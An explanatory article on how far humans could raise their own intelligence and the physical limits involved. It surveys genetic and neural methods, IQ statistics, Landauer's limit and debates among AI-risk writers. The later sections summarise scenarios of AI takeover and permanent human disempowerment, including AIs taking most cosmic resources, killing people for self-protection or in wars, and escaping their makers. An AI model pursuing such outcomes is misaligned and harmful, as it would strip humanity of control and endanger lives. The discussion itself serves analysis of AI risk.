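# How far humans could enhance their own intelligence, and the physical limits on it

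## What the question is and the quantities it turns on

Human intelligence enhancement is any attempt to make people better at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Schooling is one example, and removing lead from petrol and paint is another. The question is how far people could improve their own intelligence without help from machines smarter than they are, and whether the limit would ultimately come from the body, the state of engineering or the laws of physics. Much of the recent writing comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence and wonder whether humans could become more capable before they build something more intelligent than themselves.

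### What counts as unaided

Unaided human self-improvement means humans raising their own abilities without relying on AI more capable than they are. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart (1962) sorted the aids that people already use into four classes: artifacts, language, methods and training. He pointed out that a person with a normal brain but none of these aids could not drive through traffic or request a book from a library. Using any of these aids still counts as unaided here, as does using ordinary software, from search engines to the statistics programs that geneticists use. A chess program that beats its owner also counts as a tool, because it outperforms its owner only at chess.

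The clearest place to draw the line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines as AI capable of unbounded technological development without essential human input. Once such systems exist, people may still grow smarter, but machines could be doing the work of enhancing them. A superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, lies further along, and by that definition it need not be a machine. Whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking, is a borderline case because the mind is human in origin but runs on a computer. It belongs to the subject because people could in principle reach it without AGI, though partial success might give AI developers a large advance.

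Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about reproductive technology and AI risk, sets the most ambitious target in this literature. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he proposes creating many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the human average, which he calls strong amplification. He stops at seven because every further change to the process that makes a human being adds risk.

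### IQ and the far end of the scale

A standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population. Test publishers fit IQ scores to a normal, or bell-shaped, curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ of 160, four SDs above average, should occur once in about 32,000 people, which makes some 250,000 people alive today. An IQ of 190, six SDs above average, should occur once in a billion people, which makes about eight. An IQ of 205, seven SDs above average, should occur once in roughly 780 billion people, so the chance that even one such person is now alive is about 1 per cent.

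Those figures come from the formula for the curve, not from a count of people. The Wechsler adult scale, the best-known IQ test, uses a reference sample of about two thousand people, in which the curve predicts two or three above +3 SD and most likely nobody above +4. Its scores stop at 160, and near that ceiling one or two questions can change a score by several points. A higher score would not be based on any group of real people, because an IQ is a rank that the publisher has converted into a number. Since that number does not measure an amount of anything, a score of 200 would not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100.

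More testing would not fix this. The AI researcher and blogger Beren (2025) observes in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that only a handful of people lie deep in the tail, however many are sampled, so any model of what happens there is an extrapolation. He mentions the possibility of engineered IQs in the 300s. On the normal curve, a score of 300 corresponds to about one person in 10^40, which is far more people than could ever live, so such a score could not rank a person against others.

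By the same arithmetic, the absence of adult IQs above 200 is not evidence of a biological limit on intelligence, though there may well be one. An IQ of 200 is 6.7 SDs above the mean on the modern scale, or one in about 77 billion people. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) concluded that human intellect is as bounded as human muscle because a chart of adult IQs showed few above 150 and none above 200. The world then held fewer than three billion people, so the chart would have shown nobody above 200 with or without a biological limit.

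Test scores also differ from capability, which is the subject of the argument. Benson-Tilsen wants people with philosophical problem-solving ability, creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement, and he treats IQ as a very imperfect but sufficient stand-in for these. That is defensible within the ordinary range, but nobody has been able to check it at +7 SD. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right, people could get a perfect score three decades ago without having the abilities Benson-Tilsen wants. Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was usually what held people back. So "capability" is best taken to mean what people can get done with their tools, methods and colleagues. IQ is one input to that, and it can be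 measured only up to about 160.

### Limits of the brain, of engineering and of physics

A living brain needs food and cooling, and it has to fit inside a skull small enough to pass through the birth canal. It is also the product of a long search by evolution, which is the basis of "Algernon's law", named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story about an operation that raises intelligence. According to the law, any simple change that would make brains smarter also reduces reproductive fitness, or evolution would have made it already. In Benson-Tilsen's more careful wording, a change that evolution could have made and did not make must be neutral or harmful to fitness. The law still leaves room for enhancement. Engineers can use metal and wires, which evolution could not. A brain that burned more sugar might have starved a forager whose food supply was unreliable, but a modern office worker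 could eat more. People may also want intelligence for its own sake, even if they have fewer descendants as a result. The law is therefore a better reason to distrust pills that promise an easy gain in intelligence than to think that engineers cannot go further than evolution did.

Other obstacles are limits of current engineering, which money and time can reduce, though how fast is much disputed. A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Benson-Tilsen says current implants have fewer than 10,000 connections and guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Genetic methods rely on polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The most powerful versions would also need eggs and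 sperm grown from other cells, which Beren notes biologists have done in mice but not yet in humans.

Physics does not move. Signals cannot outrun light, any region contains a finite amount of matter, and computation that throws information away gives off heat. The last of these has an exact form, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Take a memory element that holds one bit, so that it can be in either of two states. Erasing it means forcing it into one fixed state whatever it held before. Two possible pasts have merged into one present, and the element's entropy has dropped by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics forbids the total from falling, so the surroundings must take up at least that much entropy, and at temperature *T* they do so as heat:

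*E* = *kT* ln 2

The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit, is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it used all that power to erase bits at the Landauer limit, it could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

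The limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy to erase a bit at 3 kelvin is about a hundredth of the minimum at room temperature. The limit applies only to erasure, so a machine that kept enough of a record to run every step backwards could in principle get below it.

These limits apply on very different timescales, and it is a mistake to use a limit from one timescale to predict what will happen on another. For example, the number of wires in a 2025 implant is poor evidence about what people could build in 2200, and the Landauer limit doesn't help predict what a clinic will offer in ten years.

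### How much power there is

Energy is the easiest common measure for brains, machines and stars. The table uses standard reference values, and the third column divides each figure by 20 watts, the power one brain uses.

| | Average power | In brains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 20 W | 1 | Standard physiological estimate |
| The world's data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 2.8 billion | 485 TWh over 8,760 hours (arithmetic) |
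| All human brains | 160 GW | 8 billion | 8 billion people × 20 W (arithmetic) |
| World energy use | 20 TW | 1 trillion | About 620 EJ of primary energy a year (arithmetic) |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 9 × 10^15 | 1,361 W per square metre over Earth's disc, before reflection (arithmetic) |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 2 × 10^25 | Standard astronomical value |

Data centres already draw about a third as much power as all human brains combined. The two get very different amounts of useful work from a joule, so this ratio doesn't measure how much thinking each does.

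Civilisation uses about 2,500 watts per person, enough to power 125 brains. Doubling the power of every brain on Earth would take another 160 GW, which is under 1 per cent of present energy use, before counting the energy lost in farming. So if anything keeps brains at 20 watts, it is inside the head, in heat, blood supply and wiring, rather than in humanity's total energy supply. The lower rows of the table, which matter for a different argument, show that world energy use is less than one part in 8,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that Earth catches about one part in two billion of what the Sun gives off.

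### Where the idea came from

Ashby proposed amplifying intelligence with machines instead of trying to breed better minds. The Romans, he wrote, may have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the real gain in strength came with the steam engine, which lets a stoker's small effort release a much larger store of energy. He thought intelligence could be amplified in the same way because he took it to consist of selection, picking the right answer from many possible ones. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to ring makes a one-bit choice, and the secretary who then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit choice. A designer could likewise build a machine whose power of selection went well beyond his own. This approach leads to AI rather than to improving the unaided mind. Engelbart took over the phrase "intelligence amplifier" but used it more modestly, for the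 whole system of a trained person with language, artifacts and methods. The system became more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stayed the same. To show how much the artifacts matter, he tied a pencil to a brick, wrote with it slowly and badly, and asked what civilisation would have become if that had been the only way to write. He also proposed pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to make the next ones. IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification* still uses the term much as Engelbart did, which can confuse readers of Benson-Tilsen, who means changing the brain itself.

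In a 1960s passage that Vinge quotes, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, and that this self-reinforcing improvement would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge extended the idea to people. His routes to greater-than-human intelligence included intimate links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind, alongside AI and large networks. He thought amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely easier than building pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He also distinguished speed from quality, suggesting that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand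 years might never reach a human insight. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He judged that biology could probably produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, but he expected little from implants in healthy people and thought machines had a far higher ceiling.

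### The views now in dispute

One current view, held by Benson-Tilsen, is that humans can and should make themselves far more capable. Writing as tsvibt (2025) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sees amplifying human intelligence as a main way out of the danger from AGI, provided that people first delay AGI. A second view is that matter and energy set the lasting limit. On this view, the prize is the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The danger is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives, perhaps comfortably, but never controls more than a tiny part of that endowment. Beren holds a third view, that the genetic path would take 40 to 50 years and would produce people no easier to trust than machines.

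These views answer different questions, so someone could expect great gains from genetics and still think that humanity's share of the stars matters more. Beren grants that engineered people might far outscore anyone now living, but he disagrees with Benson-Tilsen about time and trust. Deciding between them requires knowing how far biology can raise intelligence, what it would take to run a human mind on a computer, and whether smarter people would make still smarter people at an increasing rate. The argument over resources depends on when humans could command energy on the scale of the table's last rows, and on whether a small share of a very large endowment is a loss.

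## The view that humans can make themselves far more capable

The case for very large gains in human ability rests mainly on the writing of four people. Benson-Tilsen has surveyed the methods. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, want governments to ban frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and to use the time to make people smarter. Kaarel Hänni, who posts on LessWrong as kaarelh, argues that people can keep getting better at thinking without ever reaching a limit. Their views are not independent. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, lists deference to Yudkowsky among his reasons, and Hänni names the other three in the acknowledgements of *An Advent of Thought* (2025).

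Anyone who holds this view has to explain why evolution has not already made people much smarter, if that is possible and would benefit them.

### Algernon's law and the ways round it

Yudkowsky (1996) named this objection in *Algernon's Law*, and his wording covers only a "simple major enhancement". If a single mutation could make brains much better with no drawbacks, it would have arisen many times over hundreds of thousands of years, its carriers would have left more descendants, and everyone would now have it. So if people still lack such a change, either it has drawbacks or mutation could not produce it. The argument works only if intelligence helped people to leave descendants, other things being equal, a condition that Benson-Tilsen states explicitly.

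The law covers only enhancements that are both simple and major. In population genetics, chance rather than selection determines whether a variant spreads or disappears if its effect on the number of descendants is smaller than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective size of the breeding population. The usual long-run estimate of *N* for humans is about 10,000, so the threshold is about one part in 20,000. A variant that adds a small fraction of an IQ point may well fall below it, so the better and worse versions can both persist for a very long time. The law is therefore a poor argument against the genetic methods, which would combine thousands of small variants.

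Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), turned the same thought into a test for any proposed enhancement of human beings. They observe that people who tamper with complex evolved systems they poorly understand often fail or make things worse. Whoever proposes a change must therefore explain why, if it would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. If nobody can, there is a presumption against the proposal. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a forum post on the test, quotes two of the answers they accept. One, "changed tradeoffs", is that the body evolved for one environment and now has to work in another. The other, "value discordance", is that evolution favoured one thing and people want something else. Bostrom and Sandberg also accept evolutionary restrictions as an answer, meaning that evolution had no way to reach the design.

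The ways round the law in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* fit this scheme, but some are stronger than others. Reliable food means that a brain needing more energy is no longer a disadvantage, but it would not help if a variant raised both intelligence and the risk of epilepsy. People may also want intelligence for its own sake, and Benson-Tilsen adds that recent evolution may have selected against intelligence beyond some level. If so, humans lost useful variants for reasons that need not concern them now. But fitness includes staying alive and healthy, so someone who gives up fitness for intelligence may be giving up something they value.

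Engineers can use materials and power that evolution lacked, such as fibre-optic cable, which mutations could not have produced. This argument needs care, because evolution often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot do. Better designs for the mind's hardware are also possible, since an engineer can jump to a new arrangement, while evolution has to pass through intermediate forms that all survive. But nobody has such a design for a brain, and Benson-Tilsen's preferred method does not depend on one.

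The answer with the most evidence is that people can select for a single trait much more strongly than evolution did. Children are born with new mutations, some of them slightly harmful, and natural selection removes these only as fast as differences in reproduction allow. Every population therefore carries mildly harmful variants, which geneticists call its mutational load. Poultry breeders used stronger selection to get past the limit that evolution had set on body weight. The modern meat chicken is far heavier than its wild ancestors, but it is also prone to lameness and heart failure. Breeders could have chosen a slower gain with healthier birds, and anyone selecting for human intelligence would face the same choice.

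### Why seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen aims for many people at +7 SD because he thinks that getting safely through the creation of AGI will require answers to philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available. That population should already contain about eight people above +6 SD, so he chose a higher target. He does not go beyond +7 because of the added risk.

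This explains the choice of seven but does not show that seven is enough, because nobody has measured how hard the problems are. Ten thousand people at +5 SD might solve them by working together for thirty years, or even people at +9 SD might be unable to.

The same target explains why Benson-Tilsen is not interested in weak amplification, meaning methods that add less than one SD. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists many of these, including nootropics (drugs taken to think better), brain training, better sleep and mnemonic systems, and calls most of them "weaksauce". Benson-Tilsen calls getting rid of lead poisoning an absolute priority, but says it would not greatly raise humanity's maximum intelligence.

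Suppose IQ follows a normal curve and a method raised it by half an SD in a random tenth of humanity. IQs of 160 or more would become about seven times as common among the users and 1.6 times as common overall, adding some 160,000 people at that level. If everyone on Earth used the method, the expected number of people above +7 SD would rise from 0.01 to 0.3, so there would most likely still be none. Weak methods would therefore do a lot of good if the world mainly needs more people of the ability it already has, but almost no good if it needs people more capable than anyone so far.

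Benson-Tilsen also believes that returns increase with intelligence, so that raising someone's IQ from 130 to 160 benefits the world much more than raising it from 100 to 130, though he marks this claim as needing a citation. He doubts that weak methods are much easier to find than strong ones. Most candidates improve something narrow, such as alertness, and their effects do not keep adding up, since beyond a certain dose more stimulants make a person worse. In his view, the hard part is learning which interventions raise general intelligence at all, and someone who has learned that can probably make the intervention stronger. Embryo selection is his example of a weak method that works and could become a strong one. He grants that a cheap new method that measurably raised general intelligence would overturn much of this argument.

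### How he ranks the methods

The overview opens with a table that compares the methods numerically, but Benson-Tilsen warns that he "made up the made-up numbers" in it. He instead ranks the methods by whether they copy what nature has already produced or need someone to work out what makes a brain think better, and he prefers copying. Billions of people have different genomes and different abilities, so geneticists can compare them to find which variants go with higher test scores without knowing what the variants do. The resulting polygenic score does not show how to design a brain, but it may be enough to choose between genomes.

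He puts germline engineering first and calls it "the way that will work". It means making a baby from a cell whose genome has many variants associated with high IQ. He thinks that choosing the variants is a solved problem, or close to it, and that making the cell is probably not very hard. In his worked example, strong selection adds about 50 IQ points. The main bottleneck is epigenetic marks, the chemical marks that control which genes are active in a cell. A cell grown in a dish lacks the marks that an egg, a sperm or an embryo needs to develop normally, and nobody fully understands what those marks should be or how to put them in place. There are also social problems: the baby cannot consent, it takes many years to grow up, and the method is the most politically contentious on his list.

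Editing the same variants into an adult's brain would avoid the wait. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that it could add at most two or three standard deviations, because much of the genes' effect occurs while the brain is growing. By adulthood, many of the genes are no longer active and some periods when the brain learns easily have ended. The editing tools would also miss many cells and damage DNA in others.

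He ranks ways of adding connections or tissue below these. He expects little from linking a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would be useful to neurons. Neurons may be able to use other neurons, so he is more interested in connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. A link between two people might need about a hundredth as many connections, which makes it worth trying soon, though he is not sure it would make either of them much better at philosophy. Surgeons might instead transplant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons. That would be risky, and it might not help if thinking depends more on long-range wiring than on the number of cells.

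He considers whole brain emulation harder, more speculative and riskier than any method that starts from a working brain. He is also pessimistic about the tools and methods Engelbart relied on. Text editors, mathematical proof and good research groups all help people think, but thinking is mostly invisible, so people cannot find its faults and pass on corrections as they can with software. That fairly describes how hard it is to teach research skills, but it is difficult to reconcile with the past four centuries, in which science advanced enormously and the human genome hardly changed.

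### Banning AI and enhancing humans

Yudkowsky and Soares treat enhancement as one part of a larger plan. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they begin with the alignment problem, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue aims that people would endorse. They think it is solvable in principle, but they worry that human researchers who believe they have solved it are so often wrong. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who felt strongly that they understood how to make gold but did not understand it at all. Ordinary science can survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but a mistake in building a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

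Many AI researchers hope that AI will solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people could not reliably check its answer. They would rather have smarter humans work on it, because they think such humans would start out with the same basic motives as everyone else. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and correct for it. They would still make mistakes, but they would know how far to trust their own conclusions. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page of the site, illustrates this standard with an engineer who expects a project to finish on time and within budget only when it will.

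In Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, the ban has to come before enhancement, because even very capable people would need years or decades to solve the problem and could not beat AI companies in a race. The ban could not last forever, since researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to build AI or somebody would evade the controls, and Yudkowsky and Soares would not want humanity to stand still in any case. The plan is to use the several decades the ban provides to enhance people through biotechnology. They allow that narrow AI tools for biology might speed the work.

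They say that it "remains very uncertain" whether the plan would work, that they are not experts in the biology, and that humanity should also pursue other ways forward. Someone can support the ban without supporting the enhancement plan.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from intelligence to good judgement. If Anyone Builds It offers Einstein as a model because he reached general relativity from very little evidence. But Einstein spent his last thirty years on a unified field theory that did not work, and Isaac Newton, who was about as able as anyone on record, was a committed alchemist. So great ability has not reliably protected people from the error that Yudkowsky and Soares most fear. People more able than anyone who has lived may be different, but there is no evidence yet. Some of the same protection might also come from institutions that make researchers check one another's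 work.

tsvibt makes a more general case that smarter humans would lower the risk from AI. It begins with a reversal test, a form of argument that Bostrom helped to devise. Would the world be safer if everyone were less intelligent? Benson-Tilsen thinks not. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest one, so a higher level is probably safer. He admits that this is not a proof, and the first step is open to challenge, because a less intelligent humanity might never manage to build AGI. His other arguments are stronger. It is easier to make a dangerous AI than a beneficial one, so a shortage of good ideas holds back the beneficial kind more. And if millions of gifted people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on machines that might do it.

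### Whether thinking has a ceiling

In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* (2026), a reply to Beren, Hänni argues that people should improve their own abilities, through both biology and education, for at least the next hundred years, and should ban AGI. Elsewhere he finds it plausible that nobody should ever create a system smarter than humanity and separate from it. He claims that modified humans would keep roughly human values. His other main argument is that enhancement would be slow compared with the speed of human thought, so people and governments could think harder about each step. Enhanced people would also cost about as much to raise and feed as anyone else, so a person of average ability could probably still find useful work. That might not be true once companies could copy a capable AI cheaply.

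He concedes that biology sets limits. Brain volume is hard to increase by much. The human gene pool has a finite number of variants that raise intelligence, which limits what genetic methods can do at first, and writing a better way of learning into the genome from scratch would be very hard. Experiments on people would be expensive and might be immoral or illegal. His note lists these limits among the advantages of the human path because they help keep it slow.

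According to kaarelh, there is probably no ceiling on any rich thinking skill, even for people whose brains are unchanged. A skill is rich if it deals with something like mathematics or other people, where new kinds of problem keep turning up. He adds three qualifications. People often get worse at a skill after some age, but he thinks this is not because they have reached a limit. One could try to define the best possible mathematician that fits into a description of a given length, but such a mind would soon change its own ways of thinking and no longer fit the definition. For some purposes there is a top score, which a good enough performer can approach.

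The main reason, given in *thinking (ever better) will continue*, is that "How should one think?" is itself a problem without an end, and mathematics shows no sign of running out of interesting questions. Hänni would put the end of this process more than ten billion years away at the 2024 rate of thinking. He allows that growth in energy use and computation may come in a burst and then slow, and that something similar could happen to intelligence. In *An Advent of Thought*, he typically gives each of his claims a probability of 85 per cent or more, but says he worries that he is wrong about all of it.

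One reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *An Advent of Thought* shows why his last qualification matters more than he suggests. Imagine an endless series of puzzles, each as new and as hard as the one before. The first is worth half a point, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so that the total available is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1

A player who solves ten puzzles has 99.9 per cent of the points, although there are as many new puzzles left as there were at the start. The player's skill can keep growing forever while the benefit from it almost stops growing. Hänni accepts that whether a pursuit is endless depends on how one measures progress, and that mathematics may look finite to someone who wants a proof of a single theorem. Even if he is right about skill, people might not keep becoming more powerful or better off at the same rate. That depends on which problems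 matter to them and how the rewards are spread across those problems.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what this implies for AI, disagrees with Hänni for a different reason. In the same discussion, he accepts that there are endlessly many things to learn and ways of thinking, but holds that a single, finite learning algorithm, which the genome builds into the brain, can find them all. He doubts that any mathematics is permanently beyond humans, except for "humdrum reasons" such as having too few neurons to hold it all in mind at once. Hänni answers that adults do mathematics with far more than evolution gave them at birth, since people keep building new ways of thinking and use those to build others. On Byrnes's account, the brain's size and speed set the practical limit, which favours seeking gains by changing the brain, while Hänni's account gives more weight to education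 and culture.

### Deutsch's argument that human minds are already universal

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch made a bolder version of Byrnes's claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He starts from the result in the theory of computation that some machines are universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can run any program that any other computer can run. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out the steps of any program, so humans are universal in this sense. Deutsch argues that the same is true of understanding. People understand the world by inventing and criticising explanations, and he thinks a mind that can do this at all can do it for anything that has an explanation. An alien or a machine could therefore be faster than a human or remember more, but it could not understand something that humans were in principle unable to understand. People can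 already add speed and memory by using computers.

The usual objection is that humans may be unable to understand some parts of reality, just as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's version of this objection. He argues that if humans lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper did before them. If the claim is that humans could never understand some things, no matter what help they had, he says it implies that part of the world has no explanation. He regards that as an appeal to the supernatural, which anyone could make about anything.

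A commenter on *An Advent of Thought* takes the objection further, arguing that no amount of evidence would lead a chimpanzee to think of general relativity, because it cannot form the hypothesis. A person with a similar gap, on this argument, would not notice it, just as people do not see their own blind spots. Deutsch's reply gives a reason not to believe in any particular gap without evidence, but it does not show that there are none. The result about computers is mathematical, but his extension of it to understanding is a conjecture, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how people come up with new explanations.

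Even if he is right, speed and memory can make an enormous practical difference. A leading AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. Someone doing the same operations by hand, at one a second, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. Understanding a long argument may also require holding it in mind and seeing how its parts fit together, which storing it on paper doesn't achieve. Benson-Tilsen only needs his seven-SD people to work things out within a few decades, even if others could eventually grasp the same things.

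## The view that the lasting limit is the share of matter and energy

Any mind, however able, needs matter to run on. Vladimir Nesov, who posts on LessWrong, thinks this need will limit people more in the long run than anything about the human brain. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he says he thinks permanent disempowerment is the most likely outcome if AI companies carry on as they are and soon build AGI.

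### From cheap know-how to a small share

The argument has six steps:

1. Superintelligent AIs eventually reach technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. Good medicine or good government then costs only the matter and energy that go into it.
2. Matter stays scarce. Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Nesov puts the number still reachable at about 4 billion.
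3. The matter a mind may use limits how much it can compute, and so how far it can grow.
4. AIs that cared even slightly about humans would keep them alive and look after them well, because doing so would cost very little.
5. AIs that cared only slightly would use nearly all the remaining matter for their own purposes.
6. People could therefore live well, but they could never grow to match the strongest minds. Better technology would not help them, since they would already have it.

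The third step rests on physics. Jessica Taylor explains in *On eating the Sun* (2025) that the maximum number of calculations a computer could do per second is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. The Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, so anyone who wanted the largest possible computer would have a reason to take the Sun apart.

Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean every mind that develops out of present civilisation, including minds that were never human, so he cares about a limit on growth that no biological person would reach. Whoever starts with a smaller share of matter will also have to shrink or stop sooner, because protons may decay and black holes will evaporate long after the last stars have burned out.

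In the discussion under the essay, Nesov gives a 2 per cent chance that humanity captures a significant part of the cosmic endowment, a 20 per cent chance of extinction, and a 1 per cent chance of futures that seriously distort what people would have wanted. That leaves about 77 per cent for permanent disempowerment, though he does not explain how he arrived at the figures. Zvi Mowshowitz's baseline view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic. He expects people to hand power to AIs gradually, even if each AI does what its user and developer want, and thinks humans are unlikely to survive for long afterwards.

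Commenting on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim objects that the word "disempowerment" implies losing control that people now have, and that nobody has clearly defined this control. Nesov's usage partly avoids this problem because he compares humanity's share with what it could have had. But nobody owns a galaxy today, so he is describing the loss of something humanity might have gained.

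### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that AIs will care about humans at least slightly. Nesov compares such AIs to people who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. He thinks most people would not let it die out if saving it took very few resources and was completely safe. AIs might acquire a similar attitude from the human writing that companies train them on, or from partly successful efforts to give them good values.

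The AIs would also have to keep that attitude. Nesov thinks they would keep it indefinitely if they were competent and coordinated enough to stop their own and their successors' values from drifting. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives this some support by arguing that developers can test an AI in many simulated situations and may learn to read its thoughts directly. Forethought suspects that, with enough time and effort, this would solve alignment.

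Nesov suggests that the first AGIs might provide the time. A superintelligence with different aims would endanger them too, so they might halt work on it, perhaps for decades. They could have enough influence to do this without being much cleverer than the cleverest humans, because they would think faster and could copy themselves easily. One commenter instead expects any real AGI to press ahead, because it would have no attachment to its current values. Neither guess can be tested until an AGI exists.

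Finally, the view requires that humans fail to obtain more matter and energy by bargaining or by law. Nesov thinks their best chance is in the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. After that, trade might not protect them. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky points out that the law assumes both parties go on existing. It does not guarantee that a party's work will be worth enough to keep it alive, just as a horse's work can be worth less than its hay. However, people might keep a larger share through ownership than through wages.

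### The price of Earth's sunlight

The best-known objection to step 4 is that something can be very cheap and still not happen. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap so that daylight could still reach Earth, it would give up only the one part in two billion of the Sun's output that Earth catches, or more exactly

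π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.37 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.50 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

where *R* is Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, both in metres. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice the loss of $77, but that does not mean he will send it to you.

Several commenters replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his giving at around $100 million, which is about 0.06 per cent of his fortune and more than a million times the $77 in the comparison. Others answered that he chooses his causes, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that an AI might not choose humanity. Another commenter objected that humans would be asking only to keep what they already have, not for a gift. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a much more conspicuous cause than any one person who would like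 $77.

Yudkowsky calls the analogy narrow. He is right that it shows the size of the solar system gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare Earth, but Nesov does not assume the AI is indifferent. Yudkowsky says that an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do it with 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts a body. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, and the equivalent for Arnault would be about a thirtieth of a cent. Both therefore think that an AI would keep people alive if it cared about them, but not merely because doing so takes little energy. They disagree about how likely it is to care.

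Another reader asked why an intelligent being should always want more, when so many human traditions teach restraint. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI escaped to the woods and lived quietly on a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. This explains why at least some AIs would be ambitious, but it does not show that every society of AIs would let the ambitious ones take nearly everything.

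### How much a little care would buy

In the discussion under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources than sparing them. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since keeping Earth habitable might set back the AI's industrial growth by about a month. Nesov's figures give a similar result. He estimates that every few years of delay put one more galaxy out of reach. If that means one every three years, a month's delay would lose the AI a thirty-sixth of a galaxy, or about seven parts in a trillion of the 4 billion reachable galaxies.

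Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. Even so, he thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people. Rival AIs at war might strip the Earth because a few days' lead could decide which of them won, and a weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to protect itself from them. Soares adds that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another. Nesov treats these as dangers of the transition, so in his view the comfortable future might still come after a catastrophe.

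Nesov concedes that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He counts this as preserving the future of humanity, but most people would not regard it as survival.

Other commenters pointed to how humans have treated indigenous peoples and the species they have driven to extinction. Nesov had partly anticipated this by arguing that farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to mistreat them. This argument answers the comparison with factory farming well, but it is weaker against the comparison with colonialism, because settlers often wanted the land more than the labour. Earth would eventually be a negligible part of an AI's territory, but at first the AI would have to build there. Another commenter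 answered that people devote some resources to saving endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would be ample for humans.

An AI willing to devote anywhere from a billionth to a thousandth of its resources to people would produce Nesov's outcome. The top of that range is a million times the bottom, so the outcome is less fragile than one reader claimed. The reader argued that humans would die out if AIs valued them slightly less, and would get a real share of power if AIs valued them slightly more.

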